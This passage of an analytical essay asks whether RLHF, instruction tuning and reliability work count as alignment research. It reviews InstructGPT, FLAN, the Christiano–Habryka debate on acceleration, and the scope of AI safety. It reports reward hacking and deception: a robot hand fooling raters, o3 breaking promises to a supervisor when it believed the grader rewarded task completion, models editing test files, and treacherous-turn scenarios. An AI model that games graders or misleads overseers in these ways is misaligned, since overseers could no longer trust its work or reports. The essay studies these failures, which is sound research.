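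Wei and colleagues did not present any of this as alignment, and they left using such training to reduce bias and unfairness for future work. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) described a similar model, T0, in much the same terms. Its main claim was that T0 often outperformed models many times its size.

The first step of InstructGPT was also instruction tuning, so the algorithm alone cannot explain why one project was alignment research and the other was not. But the training data differed. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the collections' focus on tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked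 for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT also had an advantage because the test used the kind of prompts it had been trained on.

In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly tune models on human data before releasing them, but they distinguished their own work by its purpose. They wrote that such tuning is usually meant to make a model perform well in one company's application, whereas their work was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Under this intention test, InstructGPT is alignment research and FLAN is not.

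### Did training add ability or draw it out?

A better argument for counting RLHF as alignment research is that if GPT-3 could already do most of what users wanted, and RLHF got it to do so, then the improvement was in alignment. The Codex paper supports this by defining a model as misaligned when it could give the answer the user prefers but gives another.

Several of OpenAI's results fit this account. GPT-3 improved considerably when its prompt contained well-chosen examples, which can't have taught it much. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although over 96% of its tuning data was in English and little of it concerned code. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

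Early versions of InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". If RLHF had mainly made the model more intelligent, these scores should have gone up. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the third step, and the model then did better than GPT-3 on one of the tests. So InstructGPT would do fairly well on the comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose between gains in safety and gains in general capabilities, provided that contractors' preferences are an acceptable measure of safety, which Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt.

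But the same argument applies to FLAN. Wei and colleagues trained a version of the model on the same datasets without the instructions, and it did much worse on new types of task. Most of FLAN's advantage seems to have come from learning to respond to instructions, not from extra practice at language tasks. Instruction tuning also helped little on tasks that already took the form of text prediction, such as finishing an incomplete sentence. Both results are what one would expect if the training drew out abilities the model already had. Anyone who counts InstructGPT as alignment research for this reason should probably count FLAN too, whatever its authors called it.

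FLAN's training made larger models better at following new instructions, but it reduced performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

### Approval and benefit

The most common objection to calling RLHF alignment is that the reward model learns what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them. Casper and colleagues made this one of the main points of their 2023 survey, the first broad attempt to list the method's flaws. They separated problems that better practice could solve, such as careless raters, from "fundamental" ones, which could be solved only by a method that is no longer RLHF. They counted it as fundamental that people can be misled and that a model can learn to mislead them.

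In one case, researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images and could not judge depth, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it looked as if it was about to grasp the object. Raters can misjudge language models too. In one study, people who checked summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Models trained with RLHF can also sound confident when they are wrong, which may earn them better ratings.

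Comparisons also lose information. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. Raters always see that A is worth 1. B is worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise take it to be worth nothing. Raters therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though their own scores average 4 for B and 1 for A.

RLHF also raises the question of whose approval counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a particular group of contractors, who lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, followed OpenAI's instructions, and judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Casper and colleagues regard trying to represent a diverse society with one reward function as another fundamental flaw.

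These are serious criticisms of RLHF as a solution, but they do not show that work on RLHF falls outside alignment research. A treatment that works badly can still come from medical research. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment and a practical method of aligning products, and they ask researchers to examine how the two roles are related. The criticisms do more to weaken the claim that RLHF makes a model "try to do what people want", because a model that has learned to win approval may be trying to do something else.

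### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence about whether training of this kind has that effect. A model whose goal is to please its grader (whatever process scores its outputs, including a reward model) behaves the same as one whose goal is to carry out its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a way to distinguish the two.

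The method changes what a model believes about the grader and then checks whether its behaviour changes. Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only the preferences, never an AI acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

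Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It needed the tool to finish, so it had to either break the promise or fail. They ran the test on versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of promise-breaking:

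| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise in 87% of cases, about as often as before it had read any of the documents, so the documents had not made it dishonest. It stopped breaking its promise when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, but believing that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty had little effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

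Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model that pleases its grader while knowing that its developers want something else should not be considered "aligned". That seems right under any definition of alignment that refers to what a model is trying to do. The evidence comes from one capabilities training run, mostly on short programming tasks, so it does not show that RLHF as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT produces the same tendency. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. But the reasoning applies to RLHF too, because a reward model is one kind of grader. High ratings from contractors, which were the main evidence that InstructGPT was aligned, therefore cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that seeks reward.

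When a model misbehaves, developers usually train against the bad behaviour, but this may teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader checks.

### Rewards without human preferences

Much current training keeps the third step of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, so no one has to judge which of two responses is better. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program might run tests on the model's code or compare the model's answer with a known solution.

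*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) is a typical case of capabilities research that uses much the same methods as RLHF. The project trained small models to find answers by searching, and compared rewards for an exact match with rewards for partial overlap with the correct answer. The share of test questions answered exactly rose from about 9% before training to 35% in the best run. The project was intended as capabilities research, and most people would also classify it that way by its effects.

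Such training can change a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers measured how much each model's choice between two harmless styles of Python code depended on which style the grader supposedly preferred. The grader's supposed preference shifted the first model's choices by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after it. In the second model, whose tendency to cheat was weaker, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code.

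Training can also spread inclinations that the reward does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions, some of which also had another trait. Training made that trait more common if it occurred more often among good actions than bad ones, and rarer if the reverse was true. A company that rewards only correct code may therefore also be selecting for whatever habits tend to accompany it, whether careful checking or a willingness to cheat.

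This weakens the argument that RLHF is alignment research because it changed what the model was trying to do. Training purely for capability can also change a model's aims, sometimes for the worse. To count as alignment research on these grounds, a project would have to change the model's aims in the direction people intend, or at least investigate whether it had.

### One method in different uses

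Because RLHF can serve such different ends, it makes more sense to classify particular projects than the method as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible. A company could use RLHF for that by hiring raters to choose the more addictive of two responses. By Christiano's definition, the model would become more aligned with the company that operates it, but might serve its users worse than before. Few people would want to call this alignment research, although every step would be the same as in InstructGPT.

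It also matters whether a project is research at all. Before InstructGPT, researchers had applied RLHF to language models mostly on narrower tasks, such as summarising, and it was unclear how well it would work on whatever customers asked. OpenAI's team tested this and published the results, including the failures. A company that now runs a similar procedure on fresh data is applying the results of alignment research. Its work may well make the product more aligned, but it is easier to call that work alignment than to call it research.

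By this standard, the InstructGPT paper was alignment research, though not of the kind most relevant to models that people cannot check. Ngo's grid places RLHF in between for similar reasons. Whether the early work also hastened AI development is a separate dispute. The FLAN paper is harder to classify because it studied how to get a model to do what an instruction asks, which is close to an alignment question, but measured success only by scores on language tasks.

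Automatically checked rewards can also serve alignment research. For instance, a team could give a programming agent some impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. A team that only wanted a more dependable product could stop once the agent's reports were accurate, but a team studying alignment would also have to test whether the agent still admitted failure when it believed the grader rewarded success.

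## Did early work on RLHF do more good than harm?

Early work on RLHF could count as alignment research and still have made the world more dangerous, if its main effect was to speed up AI. Christiano, who led some of that work at OpenAI, answered this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disputed the answer in the comments, and both men put numbers on their disagreement.

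### Why Christiano did the work

Since 2015 Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people find it hard to judge consequences and because a model might make what researchers call a treacherous turn, behaving well until it could seize control and then doing so too quickly for anyone to correct it.

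Christiano wanted to work on remedies, such as scalable oversight, for the deeper problems with training on human judgements. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to were not interested in those problems because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. The remedies also relied on learning from expensive judgements. He worked on RLHF to show that such learning was practical and to get others working on RLHF's flaws.

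When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well, but a prototype with language models that year did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, built a larger team that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then applied it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

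He claims several benefits for this work. It is hard to persuade anyone to study a flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Building it let researchers test their predictions about how it would fail, which he thinks the safety community had based on weak arguments. It also showed which other research was less urgent. For example, much of the work on inferring people's values from their behaviour was useful mainly if asking them directly cost too much. And the field gained engineering experience, which it would have lacked if alignment researchers had avoided everything that makes AI useful.

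Christiano wants each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, rather than rely on "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He does not claim that all work on RLHF is alignment research. He favours projects such as training models to answer correctly where people cannot easily check them, and deliberately producing small examples of a model acting against its overseers.

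### The charges and his replies

Some critics argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, other people would have had more reason to develop it. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it unhelpful, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

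Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, since it removes behaviour that looks bad but leaves bad behaviour that looks good. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He thought companies without RLHF would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes, which seems right. He also predicted that RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. The 2026 tests on OpenAI's o3 studied a closely related failure, in which the model kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But o3 came from a capabilities run, so the tests are weak evidence that the early RLHF work was necessary.

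A third group thought RLHF was less safe than imitation. One commenter feared that RLHF moves a model away from ordinary human writing in unpredictable ways. Christiano replied that imitating chosen examples has almost the same effect, and that some of the evidence against RLHF came from a model OpenAI had trained without a reward model. But he conceded that an imitator will not deliberately do what its demonstrators would not do, while a model trained to earn high ratings may find harmful ways of getting them. He suspected that the difference in danger was small for equally useful models, but he was unsure.

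The most fundamental charge was that training on human judgements cannot align very capable systems, so RLHF gave false hope and weakened what should have been a consensus against it. Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful objection if true, because it would remove most of the benefits he claimed. But he thought almost all the arguments for failure applied only to systems above human level and did not show how far above. He also considered it an open question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments might justify a probability of 50%, but not 90%. Someone who puts it at 90% will probably think the early work was a mistake, even if it added little to OpenAI's revenue.

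### What made ChatGPT succeed?

Habryka focused on the claim about profits. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this to RLHF. He also recalled arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, while its defenders said it would not.

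Christiano replied that much else had changed. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a considerably more capable model than GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try. The public had not noticed how good language models had become, and discovered it all at once. Christiano thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that people would soon have realized how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

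The closest thing to a test was a comparison of two OpenAI models built on GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement. Users in the discussion disagreed. One had run small Turing tests on 002 with poor results and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. Another, who used OpenAI's models most days, had noticed a much bigger improvement between the original GPT-3 and 002.

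It is unclear how much this comparison can show. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the pre-training data. And since 002 also learned from human ratings, some people would call its training a form of RLHF. A small gap between the models would suggest that the reinforcement learning step added little, but human feedback could still have added a lot.

Habryka's second case was the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became known as Sydney and was often hostile to its users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested in a comment on *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023) that Microsoft had taken a GPT-4 model and hurriedly trained it on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and later added that this had proved correct. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the release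 that the model needed more training. Habryka thought Sydney showed what happened when a company used the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable".

Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. He pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that 002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, did not, although they also lacked RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find. Sydney and ChatGPT differed in so many ways that Sydney's failures are only modest evidence that RLHF mattered.

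One commenter suggested a way to reconcile the two cases, which is that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. If so, comparisons of typical answers, like those Christiano relied on, would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the worst things it might say.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, sided with Habryka and called Christiano's arguments "very suspect". He cited Sydney and OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT to a model over 100 times its size. Ngo took the larger model to be one with supervised training, but Ouyang and colleagues had compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 itself. Their finding therefore shows the value of training on human data in general and does not isolate the effect of RLHF from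 that of imitation. Ngo also conceded that InstructGPT may have learned the tastes of the particular contractors who judged it, which would shrink the effect. His better evidence is a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about Sparrow, a chatbot that Irving's team trained there. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

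### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable, and asked how much would be invested in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of that size.

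Habryka had also tried to justify the $10 billion figure. He supposed that investment could vary by about half depending on the year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That put the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it.

Christiano originally objected that such estimates add up to more than the whole. If ChatGPT gets $10 billion of credit, then the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer and Google's decisions must each get a share too. But he later pointed out a weakness in this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, then 100 separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter added that causes may also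 depend on each other. If a company needed both of its founders, each founder's effect was the whole company.

Christiano then guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He gave no formula, but said the answer would depend on factors such as diminishing returns and how fast investment was already growing. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more money for a year would add 2% to 5% of a year's progress, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. If progress grew only with the square root of spending, the gain would be about half as large.

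Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would be more harmful than most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He guessed that this made it three to five times as effective at bringing AGI closer, which would raise Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to between three and ten. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and expected the new money to attract more investment.

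| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more investment, for one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The same, with Habryka's multiplier of 3–5 | Calculated from both | 3–10 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT, including effects on the race | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
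| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

The last row comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after publishing the essay. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. A 0.3% speedup over four years is about four days. His estimate is not directly comparable with those for ChatGPT, which depended on many other people's work.

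All these figures are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the starting total. One commenter thought the big technology companies would together invest closer to $50 billion in 2023. If so, $10 billion would be 20% of the total, and Christiano's conversion would give about two months instead of one or two weeks.

Habryka worried more about the number of companies involved than about the weeks. He expected AI to be harder to regulate once both Google and Microsoft had committed to it, and he thought both were less careful than the existing AGI companies. Others replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden wave of impressive products might alarm the public into supporting regulation.

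Within weeks of the exchange, analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any earlier consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. Ten billion dollars now looks small compared with later AI investment, which made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a figure Ngo cites. Ngo also calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. Habryka was probably closer than Christiano on how much ChatGPT mattered, but a boom this large also fits Christiano's view that the technology was ready and investors would soon have noticed it.

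### Would someone else have built it?

The counterfactual impact of the early work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Christiano was confident that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3 and, in Christiano's view, would have built RLHF or something equally good.

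Habryka found this example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. He wanted an example of RLHF at a company with no connection to Christiano's circle. He did not count Anthropic, since many of its staff came from OpenAI. Over the years, people had also told Habryka that their work on RLHF might well not happen without them, and he found it inconsistent that they now said others would have done it anyway.

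The later history mostly supports Habryka's doubts. According to Ngo, people concerned about AI safety were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving, Christiano's former colleague, led the work at DeepMind. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, which Schulman had justified partly by arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. But this history shows only who built these systems first. Anyone could copy OpenAI's results once it had published them, so no one can observe how long the rest of the industry would otherwise have taken.

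Another commenter on Christiano's essay argued that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano replied that both halves of the dilemma are wrong. Even if RLHF was inevitable, doing it sooner or differently matters. By the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would also be harmless, because someone would have done it eventually. And if RLHF was not inevitable, its harm still has to be weighed against its benefits, since most useful things have some bad effects.

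This answers the dilemma, but if RLHF arrived two years early, both the research on its flaws and the products built on it could start two years early. Christiano therefore cannot dismiss the harm as inevitable while taking full credit for the benefit. A commenter on Ngo's essay called this kind of reasoning accounting fraud.

Christiano has a reason to treat the research benefits and the commercial harm differently. He says his team did the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. On this account, the research benefits began in 2017, while the commercial harm was small because companies would have had RLHF by the time they could profit from it. This is consistent, but it requires that researchers made good use of the early years and that other companies were ready by 2022. Hassabis's surprise that the method worked suggests that other companies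 might not have been ready.

### Would delay have made things worse?

Christiano also argued that the acceleration did little harm because, if nobody had used RLHF, there would have been a larger overhang, meaning unused potential that people can later exploit quickly. People would have underestimated language models for longer, he thought, so progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He made the same argument about money. He would rather the training run for a world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because lower spending leaves more room for a sudden increase.

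Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that without early RLHF, AI becomes nearly dangerous in ten years and dangerous one year later, while with early RLHF it becomes nearly dangerous in eight years and dangerous two years later. Early RLHF then leaves researchers ten years instead of eleven before AI becomes dangerous, but gives them two years instead of one to study nearly dangerous systems. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen in that final period, so he might accept the trade, but someone who thinks alignment needs decades of new theory would not.

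A commenter asked whether it would be even better if everyone agreed not to rush at the end. Christiano thought the overhang cancelled most but not all of the benefit of delay.

Ngo objects that the simplest expectation is that faster progress now leads to faster progress later, because people can build on the earlier work. An overhang argument depends on some other limit holding progress back, and Ngo thinks people assumed whatever limit suited them. Christiano used such arguments to defend better training methods, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI can do. If all of these speed up together, little is left to slow later progress. The last candidate was the supply of computer chips, but the boom has brought enormous sums into chip production. Many safety researchers also now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve its own software very fast without needing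 new chips.

A commenter defended the original argument by distinguishing when AI reaches a given level from how fast it improves after that. Even if AI improves its own software, it will do so more slowly if it starts while the world has fewer chips, so an earlier start can still make the final, dangerous period slower and safer. But the commenter conceded that the argument could fail if impressive products attract more investment in hardware. ChatGPT seems to have attracted such investment. If it brought forward the chips as well as the software, the dangerous period could come earlier without being any slower.

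Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, defends most of Christiano's case but calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Later events have weakened the overhang argument more than any other Christiano made in 2023.

### What the early start achieved

If RLHF brought AGI only a few weeks closer, a fairly modest contribution to alignment could outweigh the harm. The size of that contribution is harder to estimate.

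Christiano intended RLHF to lead quickly to more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AIs argue for and against an answer before a human judge. He hoped for a first prototype of one such method by the end of 2018. But most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from a much smaller model, and underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact.

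Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. This is too harsh on the research, since OpenAI's CriticGPT and the recent experiments with debate build directly on RLHF, but it is a fairer description of what companies have reported using in production. Marks, by contrast, thinks RLHF was the right place to start, because without it as a baseline, researchers who saw debate succeed could not tell whether the debate had helped or the human ratings had produced the result alone. He also argues that current models do far less damage than they could. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

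The estimates based on ChatGPT may also leave out an earlier harm. Christiano thinks the strongest case against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models at all, rather than that they worked on RLHF. Ngo's history connects the two. Amodei justified the scaling that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by saying that alignment research needed a model with which people could discuss human values. Irving recalled that his team had struggled to make language models follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI. If the wish to do RLHF helped to justify GPT-3, that wish affected AI progress well before ChatGPT, and estimates that start with the investment of 2023 leave that out.

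People also disagree about whether the commercial value of RLHF counts against it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) presents RLHF as an early example of alignment work that makes models more capable, but doubts that it will work for much stronger systems. The essay treats the gain in capability as an advantage because it gives companies a reason to adopt the method. This is a good argument for wanting safety methods that put companies at little disadvantage, but it does not address Habryka's complaint that RLHF in particular made the whole industry grow faster.

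Irving has since left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a statement that Ngo quotes, Irving wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI development. He still thought the arguments for such work were correct in many cases, but had found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

After Ngo published his essay, a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about most alignment research, had praised the team's follow-up paper on training models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how far they could push it. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence. It moved him slightly from thinking that the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

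## Is work on general reliability alignment research?

Most reliability work aims to make AI systems fail less often, whatever the cause, whereas RLHF aims to change what a model tries to do. Most people would agree that reliability work makes AI safer in some sense, but they disagree about whether it is alignment research, and whether "AI safety" should be a broad field that includes it or a narrow one concerned with catastrophe.

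### What reliability work covers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds of unreliability in machine learning (ML). Language models at the time made false statements, such as fluent but invented explanations of their own answers, and gave a different explanation if the user asked again. Models were also overconfident rather than well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Adversaries could fool models, for example by rotating a copyrighted image so that a detector no longer recognised it. Models also performed badly in unfamiliar conditions. A driverless car has to obey stop signs but ignore one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

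By Christiano's definition, most of these failures are not alignment failures. A car that brakes for a shirt is trying to do what its passenger wants but has made a mistake. False statements are harder to classify, because a model may not know the answer, or may know it and give a worse one. The Codex test counts the second case as misalignment. A project to reduce false statements may address both cases without distinguishing them.

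Resistance to attack is also hard to classify. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system, which would make the rotated image a security problem.

### The case for a broad field

Older safety agendas include robustness, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed robustness to conditions that differ from those in training as one of five problems. Hendrycks and colleagues list four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats this list and describes alignment as ensuring that an AI has the goals its designers intended. These agendas support calling robustness work safety research, but the last two count against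 calling it alignment research because they list alignment separately.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what published safety research is about. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383 papers.

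Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read these papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images or learn from wrongly labelled data. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which included the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its decisions. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, as well as the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Research on goals that conflict with human preferences mostly fell in a middle-sized group called "lack of control enforcement", which also included the InstructGPT paper.

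The most common contribution was a new algorithm tested in experiments. These algorithms often lacked the guarantees of theoretical papers, and only about 10% of the papers presented an algorithm with a mathematical proof. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms appeared together and found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. They conclude that AI safety continues the safety engineering of fields like aviation. They argue that tying it to existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

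The review is good evidence that many researchers use "safety" for ordinary failures, but weaker evidence about the proportions. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so a search for it was bound to find many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review left out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment research first appears. A count of how researchers use "safety" also cannot show how they ought to use it.

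Philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is human extinction or a breach of privacy. They argue that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training text. They also object to gatekeeping. If AI safety were defined by future catastrophes, two teams could run similar experiments on a present-day model, and only the team that mentioned such catastrophes would be doing safety research.

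Even this definition excludes some reliability work, because it depends on the researchers' aims. A team that makes a chatbot more accurate to sell more subscriptions is not trying to reduce harm, so its work would not count.

### The case for a narrow field

Supporters of a narrower field point out that engineers everywhere make their products more reliable because customers pay for it. Bridge builders and car makers did so long before anyone worried about AI. If alignment researchers should leave aside problems that others will solve anyway, reliability is an obvious candidate.

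Google DeepMind's safety strategy takes roughly this approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates mistakes, which no one intends, from misuse by people and from misalignment. According to the paper, standard practices such as testing should work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on human ones, and severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from the other two. The strategy therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

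Another argument is that improving average performance doesn't limit how bad the worst case can be. Suppose an agent makes honest mistakes in 2% of its tasks and deliberately sabotages one task in 100,000. Halving the mistakes would cut its overall failure rate from about 2% to about 1%, but would prevent none of the sabotage, which is the danger that most worries alignment researchers.

Finally, a broad label can hide how little work addresses misaligned goals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own review found 383 papers on AI safety, a total that might reassure someone who didn't know that the largest group was about noisy data and the smallest included work on agents that resist correction.

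### How far the broad view can answer

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but they deny that the market does enough about rare events outside past experience. To show how competition can harm safety, they cite Boeing, which cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with its rivals. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Aviation has unusually strong safety practices, so it seems unwise to assume that AI companies will do better unprompted.

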